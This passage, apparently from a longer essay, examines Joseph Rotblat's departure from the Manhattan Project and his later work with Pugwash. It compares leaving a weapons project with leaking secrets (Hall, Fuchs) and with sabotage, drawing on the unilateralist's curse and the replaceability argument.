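Rotblat helped found the Atomic Scientists' Association in March 1946. Its members included many of Britain's leading nuclear physicists, and it first published a memorandum on the international control of atomic energy. He also organised its Atom Train, an exhibition that toured Britain in 1947 and 1948 to explain the uses and dangers of nuclear energy. History News Network's *The Political Rehabilitation of Joseph Rotblat*, which draws on formerly secret government files, reports that Prime Minister Clement Attlee objected strongly to official cooperation with the train and turned down Rotblat's invitation to visit it.

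The association never became an effective opponent of British nuclear policy. Laucht (2015), in *Scientists, the Public, the State, and the Debate*, attributes its ambivalence partly to several members' government jobs and partly to a rule that it stay objective in political matters. In *The Early Days of Pugwash* (Physics Today, 2001), Rotblat recalled that once Britain had decided to make its own bomb, the vice-presidents who were close to the establishment virtually vetoed antinuclear statements. The association dissolved in 1959. As a professor at a medical college, Rotblat had more freedom to speak than a physicist on the government's payroll, but he gained that freedom by moving to London in 1950, not by leaving Los Alamos in 1944.

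He made his name with the public through the Bravo test of 1 March 1954, when the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The explosion was far larger than its designers had intended, and radioactive dust fell on a Japanese fishing boat outside the exclusion zone. Rotblat went on the BBC programme *Panorama* to explain how a hydrogen bomb, which gets energy by fusing light nuclei, differs from a fission bomb. A few months later, he met a Japanese scientist who had analysed the dust, and he realised that his explanation had been incomplete. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

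1. About 60 percent of the dust consisted of isotopes of the rare earths, a group of metals next to barium in the periodic table. They are typical fragments of split uranium.
2. Such a large share suggested that most of the bomb's energy had come from fission, not fusion.
3. A hydrogen bomb contains a fission bomb to start the fusion, but a trigger of that kind is too small to account for so much fission.
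4. A further stage of fission must therefore have followed the fusion. Ordinary uranium-238 could supply it, because the very fast neutrons from fusion will split it.

A bomb of this design spreads far more fallout than one that relies mainly on fusion. Rotblat published his conclusion in 1955 despite official opposition. He had used no secret information, but British ministers had just privately decided to build hydrogen bombs and worried that the Americans would suspect another security breach.

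The physicist Ralph Lapp worked on the same problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *Fall-Out* (1955) credits the first revelations about the extent of fallout to an article he published that February, also from unclassified information. The US Atomic Energy Commission released its own figures on 15 February. Lapp had stayed at the Chicago laboratory until the end of the war and had signed Szilard's petition against the use of the bomb. Both men alarmed the public by the same means, although only one had left the project.

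Rotblat shared his findings with the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had appeared on the same *Panorama* programme. Russell drafted a statement on the danger of thermonuclear war, which became known as the Russell–Einstein Manifesto. Eleven people signed it, including Albert Einstein, shortly before he died, and Max Born, who had refused to work on the bomb. Russell presented it in London on 9 July 1955. He asked Rotblat to chair the event because reporters might ask technical questions about the hydrogen bomb, and Rotblat was the only signatory who had worked on the Manhattan Project.

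The manifesto called for a conference of scientists from both sides of the Cold War. In July 1957, 22 of them from ten countries met in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton, who was born there, paid for the meeting. The participants agreed to continue, though the organisers had thought the meeting would probably break up in disagreement, and Rotblat became secretary-general of the Pugwash Conferences in 1959. Scientists attended as individuals, usually without reporters present, and could keep talking when relations between their governments broke down.

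Both the Soviet and British governments tried to use the Pugwash conferences. In 1960 the Soviet government invited Pugwash to send delegates to a disarmament congress in Moscow. Rotblat opposed this as propaganda that would discredit the conferences in the West. After Rotblat won the argument, the Soviet scientist who had formally presented the invitation thanked him privately. The British Foreign Office, which had regarded the early conferences as little better than communist fronts, tried to place reliable scientists in them and then to have the Royal Society take over British participation. By October 1963 an official was complaining that Rotblat would not "pay any attention to what we think".

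History News Network credits Pugwash with a key part in bringing about the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which ended American, British and Soviet nuclear tests in the atmosphere. British officials had come to value the conferences, and the government made Rotblat a CBE in 1964 for organising them. But the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and public alarm about fallout also pushed governments toward a treaty, so it may not have depended on Pugwash, and nobody can say how much the conversations there added. In 1995 Rotblat and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize equally for their efforts "to diminish the part played by nuclear arms in international affairs" and eventually to eliminate such arms (citation quoted in Holdren 2005, *Retrospective*).

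### Did any of this depend on his having left?

As far as the evidence goes, very little of Rotblat's later influence came from his leaving Los Alamos. He did not publish his reason for leaving until 1985. By then he had helped to found the Atomic Scientists' Association, exposed the design of the Bravo bomb, signed the Russell-Einstein Manifesto and spent 28 years on Pugwash. He may have told some friends earlier, since he said in the interview with Sherwin that he felt free to discuss such matters once he was back in Britain. But he had not used his departure to win over the public or governments. Only the Nobel Prize came after the 1985 essay, and its citation does not mention Los Alamos.

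Russell wanted Rotblat in the chair because of what he had learned on the project, and would have had the same reason to choose him if he had stayed until August 1945. Rotblat's fear of an arms race also came from the project, through his morning talks with Niels Bohr. He made his two resolutions after Hiroshima, and the bombing had the same effect on many people who had stayed. Robert Wilson, for example, gave up secret work after the war.

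Several of Rotblat's closest partners at Pugwash had stayed on the bomb project to the end. Rotblat drew up the agenda for the first conference with Eugene Rabinowitch, a Chicago chemist who had written most of the Franck Report. Szilard was there, and so was Victor Weisskopf, who had attended Wilson's meeting at Los Alamos.

Leaving may have helped Rotblat in ways that no record would show. Having left once, he may have found it easier to defy Chadwick in 1949 and the Foreign Office in the 1960s. He could also campaign without having to explain why he had kept working after Germany's defeat. These advantages are plausible, but people who had stayed did the same work without them.

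### What happened to the arguments from inside

Bohr had the best access of anyone who argued from inside. In 1944 he urged Roosevelt and Churchill to consider telling other nations, including the Soviet Union, about the bomb before the war ended, in the hope of agreeing on international control. According to Byers, Roosevelt listened sympathetically but wanted to know what Churchill thought. Churchill angrily rejected the idea. That September the two leaders signed a note in which they contemplated using the bomb on Japan, turned down Bohr's proposal, and ordered enquiries to make sure that he leaked nothing to the Russians.

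When Einstein learned that Bohr had failed, he suggested that the two of them inform leading scientists in the key countries directly. Bohr refused because he thought they should respect wartime security. This kept him within the law but left him with nobody else to approach, since the only two people who could change the policy had said no.

Leo Szilard tried next, with a memorandum he wrote for Roosevelt in March 1945. He argued that the bomb's long-term effects mattered more than its use in the current war. He pointed out that an enemy would not need aircraft, because agents could smuggle bombs into American cities and set them off later. Einstein wrote to Roosevelt asking him to see Szilard, but Roosevelt died on 12 April with the letter unopened on his desk.

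Szilard then tried to reach the new president, Harry Truman, and got an appointment with James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state. He wanted to discuss an international agreement. By his account, Byrnes was worried about Soviet control of Eastern Europe and thought that possession of the bomb would make the Russians "more manageable". Szilard had argued that the bomb would start an arms race, while Byrnes saw it as a diplomatic asset, and better access would not have settled that disagreement.

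By June an official body, the Interim Committee, was advising the government on atomic energy. Stimson chaired this small group of officials and science administrators, and four physicists advised it: Oppenheimer, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory. On 1 June the committee agreed that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible. Compton had told his senior staff that the committee existed, but apparently not what it would advise.

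James Franck and six colleagues at Chicago, including Szilard, Rabinowitch and the chemist Glenn Seaborg, finished their report ten days later. They argued that an unannounced attack on Japan would lose the United States public support around the world, set off an arms race and spoil the chances of an agreement to control the weapon. They proposed a demonstration in an uninhabited area instead. According to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), they wanted to invite representatives of the new United Nations to it. Their case was mainly about American interests and the future of arms control, so an official could accept it without sharing their moral objections.

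Compton sent the report to Stimson on 12 June with a covering memorandum, which Byers thinks he meant to weaken the report's effect. In it he assured Stimson that the panel of four physicists, himself included, would consider the matter within a few days. He also complained that the report had left out two important considerations, which Byers says was untrue. Four days later the panel answered, "We see no acceptable alternative to direct military use." The Chicago scientists had sent their objection through a superior who disagreed with it, to a committee that had already decided.

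Szilard next wrote a petition to Truman. He did not expect it to stop the bombing, but he wanted many scientists to go "clearly and unmistakably on record" as opposing it on moral grounds. The final version, dated 17 July, asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan knew in detail what terms the Allies would impose and had still refused to surrender. Szilard and 69 others at the Chicago laboratory signed it. Oppenheimer discouraged an attempt to circulate it at Los Alamos.

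Szilard sent the petition through official channels, as the rules required. Compton passed it to the Army on 24 July, the day before the Army issued the order to drop the bombs. Groves held it until 1 August, then sent it to Stimson's office, where it stayed. Truman was in Germany for the Potsdam conference and never saw it. After the war, the Army classified the petition and stopped Szilard from publishing it, so for years he could not even put the signatories on record, as he had wanted.

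The Army wanted to know how representative the protesters were, and Compton asked Farrington Daniels, who now ran the Chicago laboratory, to poll the staff. On 12 July, 150 scientists chose one of five options:

- Use the bombs in whatever way would be militarily most effective in bringing a prompt surrender: 23 votes (15 percent).
- Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use: 69 (46 percent).
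- Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use: 39 (26 percent).
- Make no military use of the bombs, but demonstrate them publicly: 16 (11 percent).
- Keep the work secret and do not use the bombs in this war: 3 (2 percent).

The result depends on what people meant by "a military demonstration in Japan". If it counts as an attack, the first two options add up to 61 percent in favor of military use, but if it counts as a warning, the last four add up to 85 percent against an immediate all-out attack. When Compton forwarded the petition, he reported that the most popular option was also his own preference. But its supporters had asked for Japan to get another chance to surrender before full use, and few of them can have pictured the demonstration as the destruction of a city. The poll is the only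 count of opinion among the project's scientists before Hiroshima, and only 15 percent of them chose the option closest to what the government did.

These efforts failed for different reasons. Churchill and Byrnes heard the argument and disagreed with it, Roosevelt died, and Truman never received the petition. But in every case, the secrecy that had kept Rotblat quiet also meant that the scientists could appeal only to their superiors, who could ignore them without explaining why.

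### After Hiroshima

Once the government announced the bomb, scientists could speak to Congress and the newspapers. *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (Drueding, 2004) describes a movement made up mostly of former Manhattan Project workers, with separate groups at Chicago and Los Alamos and a national federation. Its members campaigned for civilian control of atomic research and some form of international control of the weapon.

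The scientists who stayed to argue helped win civilian control of atomic energy. In October 1945 the War Department backed the May–Johnson bill, which would have allowed serving officers to run atomic energy and imposed heavy penalties for security breaches. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence endorsed it, as they had endorsed using the bomb in June. This time the younger scientists could answer in public. They lobbied congressmen and gave interviews, and the bill stalled. The Atomic Energy Act that Truman signed on 1 August 1946 put five civilian commissioners in charge instead. Politicians who distrusted the Army for their own reasons also helped.

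The people who had discussed the bomb together at Chicago had an advantage here over Rotblat, who had left alone and in silence and had to build an organisation in Britain from scratch. They already knew who agreed with them, and Rabinowitch could develop the ideas of the Franck Report in a long series of articles as editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, founded in December 1945. The report itself was public by 1946, since Physics Today cites a version printed in the *Bulletin* that year, although Byers says that the government declassified it only years later.

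Under civilian control, the new commission went on making bombs. The scientists had less success with international control, the aim that Bohr and Franck had cared about most. A 1946 government report that Oppenheimer helped write proposed an international authority for atomic energy and the disposal of all existing bombs once adequate controls were in place. The proposal resembled one that Churchill had angrily dismissed two years earlier. The United Nations could not agree on a plan, and the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

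## How does leaving compare with leaking and sabotage?

Leaking did more than leaving to change which countries had the atomic bomb, and when. The scientists who passed secrets to the Soviet Union probably brought its first test forward by a year or two, whereas Rotblat's departure had no visible effect on the American bomb. But the leakers could not take the secrets back, and everyone else had to live with the result. Sabotage is harder to assess because no Allied scientist is known to have tried it for reasons of conscience, and the best-known claim of it, that German physicists deliberately held back, is probably wrong.

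### Theodore Hall

Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist at Los Alamos, made contact with Soviet intelligence in the autumn of 1944, at about the time Rotblat decided to leave. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Spy Suspect Says He Feared Nuke ‘Monopoly’ in 1944*, Hall gave a page of notes on the bomb to Saville Sax, his old Harvard roommate, who took it to a Soviet officer in New York. The article was about *Bombshell* (1997), a book on Hall by the journalists Joseph Albright and Marcia Kunstel.

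Hall was 71 and living in England when he gave two written statements. He did not admit to any particular act of espionage. He said that during 1944 he had worried about "the dangers of an American monopoly of atomic weapons" if a depression followed the war. He did not explain the connection, but presumably he thought a country in economic crisis might turn aggressive. To help prevent a monopoly, he "contemplated a brief encounter with a Soviet agent", just to tell the Soviets that the project existed.

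Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, is suspicious of this explanation because it was easier to talk about the balance of power in 1997 than in 1944. He thinks that ideology and ego both played a part, and that Hall was a very clever teenager who believed he knew better than everyone else. Hall himself came close to admitting this, though in his seventies he still thought he had been right.

Other leakers gave the same reason much closer to the time. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist on the Canadian side of the project, gave the Soviets samples of uranium and a report on atomic energy. A 1994 Federation of American Scientists study of how atomic scientists had used their influence quotes his explanation that he wanted to make sure atomic energy was not confined to the United States. He called the affair extremely painful and said he took part only because "this was a contribution I could make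 to the safety of mankind". David Greenglass, an Army machinist at Los Alamos, testified that he had thought two great powers with the bomb "would offset each other". Both men gave these explanations after their arrest, when they had every reason to choose a respectable motive. But the argument was clearly familiar before 1997, so Hall did not need to invent it in old age.

The idea that somebody should tell the Russians about the bomb was also familiar at Los Alamos, though holding it was very different from handing them documents. An unnamed scientist there told the FBI that Fuchs was perhaps the only one who had acted on a theory that almost all of them accepted. Martin Deutsch, the colleague to whom Rotblat may have mentioned Groves's remark about the Soviets, later said that most people thought the Russians should hear that the bomb existed. He had feared that the United States would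 keep the bomb secret by not using it, then start "pushing the Russians around".

Like Hall, Rotblat feared an American monopoly after the war, according to The Nation, which also names Bohr and Szilard. But Rotblat left because he thought Germany had no bomb project, and he could act on that by stopping work. Hall objected to what the United States might do with a finished bomb, and his resignation would have delayed it by a few weeks at most. His objection therefore gave him a reason to consider leaking that Rotblat's reason for leaving did not.

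### Klaus Fuchs

Fuchs had stronger political convictions and started much earlier. He had risked his life as a communist student in Germany as the Nazis rose to power. According to MI5, the British security service, he offered secrets to the Soviet Union in late 1941, after Germany invaded it, and later said he believed the Soviets had a right to know about the project. He had already ignored Born's advice to stay out of bomb work. Los Alamos did not yet exist, so he cannot have been reacting to an American monopoly.

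In his confession, Fuchs said he had had "complete confidence in Russian policy" and believed that the Western Allies were deliberately letting Russia and Germany fight each other to the death. The Federation of American Scientists points out that Harry Truman, then a senator, had publicly recommended helping whichever side was losing so that the two would kill as many of each other as possible. Fuchs did not spy for money, and he refused $1,500 that his courier, Harry Gold, once offered him.

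Fuchs managed the deception by dividing his mind into two compartments, one in which he could be an honest friend to his colleagues and another in which he worked for the Soviets. He called this "a controlled schizophrenia". It worked so well that the news of his spying astonished everyone who had known him at Los Alamos. Hans Bethe, who had headed the theoretical division there, insisted that Fuchs had worked very hard for the Americans, the British and the Russians.

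Hall and Fuchs both intended to reveal very little. Hall expected "a very limited contact" but added that "it was not to be". In *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, an extract published by The National Archives, Fuchs said he had at first meant only to tell the Russians that work on a bomb was under way. They asked for more details, he agreed, and he ended up giving them the principle of the plutonium bomb's design, which he considered the worst thing he had done. After the war, at the British atomic laboratory at Harwell, he began to doubt Soviet policy and to withhold some information, but he was still handing over material in early 1949.

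A leaker is in a weak position to refuse a second request, because the recipient can expose them. Nunn May did manage to stop. After the war the American government published some information about the bomb, and international control seemed possible, so he decided that secret meetings were "no longer appropriate". He did not keep his next appointments, but the Soviets already had the information he had given them.

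### How much time did the leaks save?

Most published estimates of how much leaks sped up the Soviet bomb are between one and two years. Gordon Dean, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, said in November 1950 that Fuchs had sped it up by that much, according to Papers Past's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. In April 1951, the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* estimated at least 18 months for Fuchs, Nunn May, Greenglass and the Italian-born physicist Bruno Pontecorvo combined, without counting Hall. Pontecorvo had fled to the Soviet Union in 1950, and the committee conceded that he might not have passed on anything before then.

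The committee based its figure on the American project rather than on Soviet records. It judged that the project would have been at least 18 months further ahead if the United States had known early in the war what the Soviets had learned through espionage by the end of 1945. It added that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb unaided.

Later claims came from people with reputations at stake. In 1993, when retired Soviet spies were competing for recognition, Russian television credited Fuchs alone with saving the Soviet bomb project at least two years. Yuli Khariton, the former scientific head of the Soviet weapons laboratory, disagreed. In *The Khariton version*, he and Smirnov reject the claim that Soviet intelligence rather than Soviet physicists was responsible for the first Soviet bomb.

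David Holloway, who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb*, a standard history of the Soviet project, thinks that Soviet physicists could have built the bomb without the intelligence, but more slowly. In Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), he recalls Khariton telling him that the physicists copied the American design because they were under pressure to finish quickly. But the information was of limited use without uranium, and in August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get enough. That spring, Khariton and a colleague had found a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town. Igor Kurchatov, who directed the project, said this saved a year in building the first reactor. The find may therefore have helped the project as much as years of espionage did.

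Wellerstein gives two more reasons for caution about how much time spying saved the Soviets. Soviet scientists did not fully trust what the spies sent and repeated all the work themselves, and most of the effort in making a bomb goes into producing the uranium or plutonium. The Soviets also had their own design, which later proved workable. One to two years saved is a reasonable guess, but nobody has shown how to calculate it, and there is no separate figure for Hall. If the guess is right, the American monopoly, which lasted about four years, would have lasted five or six without the spying.

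The effect of a leak also depends on whether the recipients believe it. The British MAUD report, which concluded that a bomb was feasible, reached Moscow through another Soviet agent in October 1941. Lavrenti Beria, who ran Stalin's secret police, suspected that the information was too good to be true and might be a trap. The German army was also approaching Moscow, and Stalin did not order research on a bomb until September 1942.

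### Did German physicists hold back on purpose?

The journalist Robert Jungk popularised the claim that Germany's physicists had sabotaged Nazi work on an atomic bomb. In *Brighter Than a Thousand Suns*, published in German in 1956, he contrasted them with their colleagues in the democracies, who had built one. Thomas Powers made a more detailed case in *Heisenberg's War* (1993), and the Federation of American Scientists accepted it, writing that the Germans "just quietly dragged their feet". In Powers's account, Heisenberg and others convinced officials that a bomb would be too big a job, take too long and probably fail. Heisenberg never begged for an all-out effort or warned that the Allies might succeed.

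In April 1941 a colleague of Heisenberg's sent word to America that Heisenberg "tries to delay the work as much as possible". The other evidence is mostly later recollections. The physicist Otto Haxel recalled that the Germans slowly came to trust one another until each "carried the other's life in his hands" and they could talk freely. Max von Laue said that none of them had wanted to give Hitler such a weapon.

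Heisenberg encouraged this version but did not fully vouch for it. In the 1950s he said that under a dictatorship, only people who pretend to collaborate can actively resist. In *Two Letters from Werner Heisenberg to Robert Jungk*, he told Jungk in November 1956 that Jungk had captured the atmosphere among atomic scientists very well. But he warned that his own account was an "after the fact analysis of a very complicated psychological situation" and was unlikely to be accurate on every point. In American Repertory Theater's *What Really Happened in Copenhagen*, Gerald Holton, a historian of science at Harvard, points out that Jungk left out significant parts of the letter when he printed it. Jungk's readers therefore got a more confident version than Heisenberg had written.

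Niels Bohr was one of those readers. Heisenberg had visited him in occupied Copenhagen in September 1941, and Jungk printed Heisenberg's account of their conversation. Bohr drafted a reply, which the Niels Bohr Archive dates to late 1957 or early 1958, but he never sent it and kept it in his copy of the book. *New letters expose war-time secrets* (Durrani, 2002) reports that Bohr remembered Heisenberg saying he had worked flat out on atomic weapons for two years and was sure Germany would win. Bohr did not believe that the Germans had wanted to prevent a bomb. Holton adds that, according to Bohr, Heisenberg and his colleague Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker told a Danish physicist that refusing to cooperate with Germany could only bring disaster on Denmark.

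Bohr wrote the drafts 16 years after the visit, so his memory deserves the same caution as Heisenberg's. Even if Heisenberg was sabotaging his own government's work, he could hardly have told a foreigner in an occupied city. The drafts are good evidence that Bohr heard no hint of resistance, but weaker evidence of what Heisenberg was doing in Germany.

The Farm Hall recordings are more useful, because the speakers did not know anyone was listening. In 1945 the British interned ten German scientists in a country house near Cambridge and hid microphones in it. According to Holloway, when the BBC announced the bombing of Hiroshima at six o'clock on 6 August, Heisenberg did not believe it was an atomic bomb and thought some dilettante had fooled the Americans. The nine o'clock news convinced him. The Germans then discussed how much uranium such a bomb would need, and Heisenberg was very unclear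 about it. That evening Weizsäcker suggested they had failed because the physicists had not wanted to succeed. Otto Hahn replied that he did not believe it, although he was thankful they had failed.

Powers argues that Heisenberg knew the right amount all along and hid it. Critics think Heisenberg never worked it out. Rudolf Peierls, once Heisenberg's assistant, said that Heisenberg was very bad at arithmetic. Holloway describes an explanation in between, in which Heisenberg was not eager to build a bomb and so never tried to find out what it would take.

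That explanation fits best. When Speer asked in 1942 what resources the physicists needed, Heisenberg requested so little money that Speer decided the physicists were not serious. But their estimate of at least three to five years was honest. The United States, with far more money and no bombs falling on its factories, needed another three years. Heisenberg did not have to lie to end the project, and a lack of enthusiasm is not sabotage. In her 1945 letter to Hahn, Meitner did not credit her old colleagues with even passive resistance.

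A conspiracy to go slow would also have been fragile. Heisenberg said in the 1950s that in the summer of 1939 twelve people could still have prevented atomic bombs by mutual agreement. The Federation of American Scientists replied by imagining a German Edward Teller, who could have gone over his colleagues' heads, promised Hitler a bomb in six months and denounced Heisenberg for stalling. One defector would have been enough to break the agreement. If each of the twelve had a 90 percent chance of keeping it, independently of the others, the chance that all twelve would keep it is 0.9¹², or about 28 percent.

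Even successful sabotage in Germany would not have stopped the American project, because the Allies could not have been sure it had worked. British intelligence had concluded by the summer of 1943 that there would be no German bomb. When Michael Perrin, its adviser on atomic matters, told Groves this, Groves answered, "Well, you may be right, but I don't believe you."

The official history gives a figure of about 200 suspected cases of sabotage on the Allied side, but the figure does not identify any scientist who spoiled work on the bomb for reasons of conscience, and no such person seems to have come forward later. Successful sabotage could have been mistaken for an ordinary fault. Still, several Soviet spies eventually explained their actions, and a saboteur who had tried to prevent Hiroshima would have had a more sympathetic audience than the spies did.

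### The same tests for leaving, leaking and sabotage

The table compares leaving, leaking and sabotage. Leaking here means giving secrets to a rival state, as Hall and Fuchs did. The entries for sabotage are the least certain because they are based on what sabotage would involve rather than on a proven case.

| | Leaving | Leaking | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much can one person change? | Usually very little | Perhaps a year or two in the date of another country's bomb | A few weeks for a technician, possibly the whole project for its leading scientist |
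| Can the person undo it? | Largely: they can return, or someone can replace them | No | In part: colleagues can repair a fault but not recover the time |
| What happens if the person is mistaken? | The project loses one worker | A dangerous government may gain a weapon | The person's own side may lose a race that mattered |
| Can anyone hold the person to account? | Yes, if they give their reason | Only if investigators catch them | Only if investigators catch them |
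| What might it cost the person? | A career, and suspicion | Prison or death | Prison or death |

Leaving is not always open to scrutiny. Rotblat gave a false reason for leaving Los Alamos, at the Army's insistence, so his colleagues there could not question his judgement about Germany. But Chadwick knew the real reason and could argue with him before he went. When Hall decided to leak, he told Sax and then a Soviet officer, neither of whom was likely to talk him out of it.

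A mistaken decision to leak is harder to correct than a mistaken decision to leave. Fuchs came to disapprove of "a great many actions of the Russian Government", but he could only pass on less information from then on. If Rotblat had learned in January 1945 that Germany had a bomb after all, he could have asked Chadwick to send him back.

The exposure of a leak can also do damage the leaker never considered. Fuchs signed his confession on 27 January 1950. Four days later, Truman announced that the United States would continue work on the hydrogen bomb. The Federation of American Scientists thinks the confession did not determine the advice Truman received but may have made his decision politically inevitable. According to Holloway, Beria had taken no action on a Soviet hydrogen bomb since the previous summer. After the announcement he immediately asked for draft orders, and Stalin signed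 them within the month. Anyone who leaked to steady the balance between the two powers would have been dismayed.

The legal penalties were severe but uneven. Nunn May received ten years in prison and Fuchs 14, of which he served nine and a half, according to Time's *Return of the Traitor*. The United States executed Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, who had recruited Greenglass. Prosecutors never charged Hall, because he had used a different courier and the FBI lacked evidence usable in court. He said of the Rosenbergs' execution that he and his wife "were pretty close to being consumed". Groves's officers caught none of the spies at Los Alamos during the war, though they compiled a thick, false file on Rotblat. After Fuchs's conviction, British security officers put other atomic scientists under surveillance, and the suspicion harmed some of their careers.

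How severely scientists are punished for leaving depends on the government. In late 1945 the Soviet physicist Peter Kapitsa wrote twice to Stalin asking to withdraw from the bomb project, and complained that Beria was unfit to run it. Stalin let him live but removed him from all his posts, and he spent seven years effectively under house arrest. Kapitsa later said that his reasons had been neither moral nor political. A Soviet scientist who gave a moral reason would probably have been punished more severely.

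### The case for leaking

A defender of Hall can start from the weakness of the alternatives:

1. A government with the only atomic bombs can use them, or threaten to, without fear of retaliation.
2. A scientist who leaves does not change this, because the government still has the bombs.
3. A scientist who argues from inside can appeal only to officials who want the monopoly. Bohr reached Roosevelt and Churchill in person and failed.
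4. The rival will build a bomb eventually. A leak shortens the period in which only one side has one.
5. If that period is dangerous enough, the leak makes everyone safer, including people in the leaker's own country.

The fear behind this argument had some basis. Szilard, who never leaked, said that he and his colleagues stopped fearing Germany in 1945 and began to fear how their own government might treat other nations. In 1948 Bertrand Russell thought that threatening immediate war might make the Soviet Union disarm. Groves wrote in 1961 that the threat of one-sided atomic war would pass only when each great power had a full arsenal. Andrei Sakharov, who designed Soviet hydrogen bombs before he became a dissident, never renounced that work. He wrote that he had believed the world was safer with more than one nuclear power.

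But the fourth step weakens the argument as well as supporting it. If the Soviet Union was going to have a bomb by 1950 or 1951 anyway, the leaks shortened the American monopoly by only a year or two, and their benefit was limited to preventing whatever would have gone wrong in that time. If it was not, the leakers gave Stalin a weapon he would otherwise have lacked.

The United States also did not attack during the four years when it alone had the bomb. Robert Serber, a Los Alamos physicist, said that people who feared it would "did not understand America". Some of the most alarming talk of preventive war came after the monopoly ended. David Lilienthal, who headed the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote in his diary in late 1949, soon after the first Soviet test, about a congressman who wanted to destroy the Soviet Union before it could do the same to the United States. An earlier Soviet bomb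 may have brought forward the danger that the leakers wanted to avoid. This does not prove that Hall was wrong to be afraid in 1944, since he could not know how the next five years would go, but he also could not know enough to justify leaking.

### The case against it

The strongest objection to leaking is that one person imposes a risk on everyone without asking them. The Federation of American Scientists calls such people "arrogators", because they claim for themselves a decision that belongs to others. The objection would apply even if Hall had been better informed about the Soviet Union. Millions of people had an interest in whether Stalin got the bomb sooner, and none of them could object.

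A mistaken leak is also likely because any one person can act alone. Dean said in 1950 that about 150 people in the United States would know how to make the bomb. Suppose that a leak would do more harm than good, and that each of these people has a 1 percent chance of wrongly concluding the opposite and acting on it. The chance that at least one of them leaks is 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 78 percent. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Even if everyone is careful, the outcome depends on whoever makes the worst mistake. The real chances were not independent, because the scientists talked to each other, but the problem remains. If the same 150 people were deciding whether to leave, with the same 1 percent error rate, the project would lose one or two of them and carry on.

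A defender of leaking can answer that governments also impose risks on people without asking them. A handful of officials decided to build the bomb and to use it, and most of Congress did not know that it existed. The Federation of American Scientists made the same criticism of Edward Teller, who broke no law but, in its view, pushed the United States into building the hydrogen bomb by exaggeration. These cases show that legal authority does not guarantee good judgement, but they do not show that a 19-year-old would judge better, and voters could at least remove Truman from office.

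The objection is much weaker when a person only stops contributing. Rotblat did not need anyone's permission to stop working, since his leaving put others at little risk if he was wrong. This is the main moral advantage of leaving over leaking, and it exists because leaving changes so little.

### Who receives the secret

A scientist can disclose information to a rival government, to the public, or to a lawful overseer such as a legislature or a court. Hall and Fuchs passed secrets to the Soviet government, which also kept them secret, so neither American nor Soviet citizens learned anything that would have helped them argue about the bomb.

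Their leaks did not create openness between the governments either. Bohr had wanted Roosevelt and Churchill to tell Stalin about the bomb. Stalin instead learned of it from spies, so he also knew that his allies were hiding it from him. Holloway doubts that Bohr's plan would have stopped Stalin from wanting his own bomb. But he thinks that if Truman had openly told Stalin at Potsdam about the bomb and the need to discuss it, relations after the war might have been somewhat less poisonous. Spies could not have achieved this, because the disclosure had to come from a government.

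Telling the public lets people debate a policy, and the scientist can do so under their own name. In 1944 it would also have shown Germany and Japan that the Allies thought a bomb was feasible, so it was a worse choice during the war than afterward. What the scientist reveals also matters a great deal. Citizens can decide whether their government should build a weapon if they know that it exists and what it does, without knowing its design. Rotblat raised public alarm about fallout in 1955 without using any secret information.

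A lawful overseer can receive more information, because it can keep a secret and still investigate. But a scientist in 1944 had hardly anyone to approach. The Senate had a committee investigating waste in war production, and its chairman, Harry Truman, had asked about the project's huge spending in 1943. He dropped the inquiry when Stimson told him the project was secret, and learned what the money was for only after he became president.

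## Does leaving matter if someone else takes the job?

Leaving a weapons project can matter even when someone else takes the job, though seldom because it delays the weapon. The replacement makes up most of the lost work and may do it faster or less carefully. A better reason for leaving is that a person who stays contributes to something they think is wrong, even if the project could easily manage without them.

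### The replaceability argument

Rotblat's departure had no visible effect on the date of the bomb. A colleague who shared his doubts could have turned that into an argument for staying:

1. If I leave, the project will find someone else.
2. That person will do much the same work.
3. The project will therefore finish the weapon at about the same time whatever I do.
4. So leaving does no good, and staying does no harm.

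The philosopher William MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, explains that the difference a worker makes is the good she does minus the good that would have been done by whoever otherwise had her job. If a charity worker saves ten lives a week and the other person would have saved nine, she makes a difference of one life a week. By the same reasoning, a weapons designer whose replacement would be just as good seems to make no difference to the harm done.

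80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) is the career-advice organisation's apology for promoting the replaceability argument too simply, at times as a partial defence of harmful jobs. The argument shows that a person's real effect is smaller than it looks, but not how much smaller, and "50% of a lot of harm is still a lot of harm". Employers often cannot fill a skilled job at the same salary, and the best candidate may be much better than the next. Physicists were probably hard to replace during the war. Vannevar Bush wrote to Princeton asking for George Reynolds by name, which suggests that not just any graduate student could do the work.

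### How long does a departure delay the work?

The delay that a departure causes is the time lost in handover plus the gap between what the leaver and the replacement would contribute. Both can be measured in weeks. Suppose the leaver needs W more weeks to finish a task, the job stands empty for h weeks, and the replacement works at r times the leaver's speed. The replacement then needs W/r weeks, so:

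delay = h + (W/r − W)

The numbers below are invented, with W at 40 weeks and h at 4.

| Replacement's speed (r) | Weeks the replacement needs | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 50 | 4 + 10 = 14 weeks |
| 1 | 40 | 4 + 0 = 4 weeks |
| 1.25 | 32 | 4 − 8 = −4 weeks |

In the last row the replacement is so much faster that the task ends four weeks sooner than if the first person had stayed.

A late task delays the whole project only if the rest of the work has to wait for it. If the rest will take ten weeks longer than this task anyway, the 14-week delay holds up the project by only four weeks, and the four-week delay doesn't hold it up at all. Rotblat was in roughly that position, since the uranium bomb had to wait for Oak Ridge.

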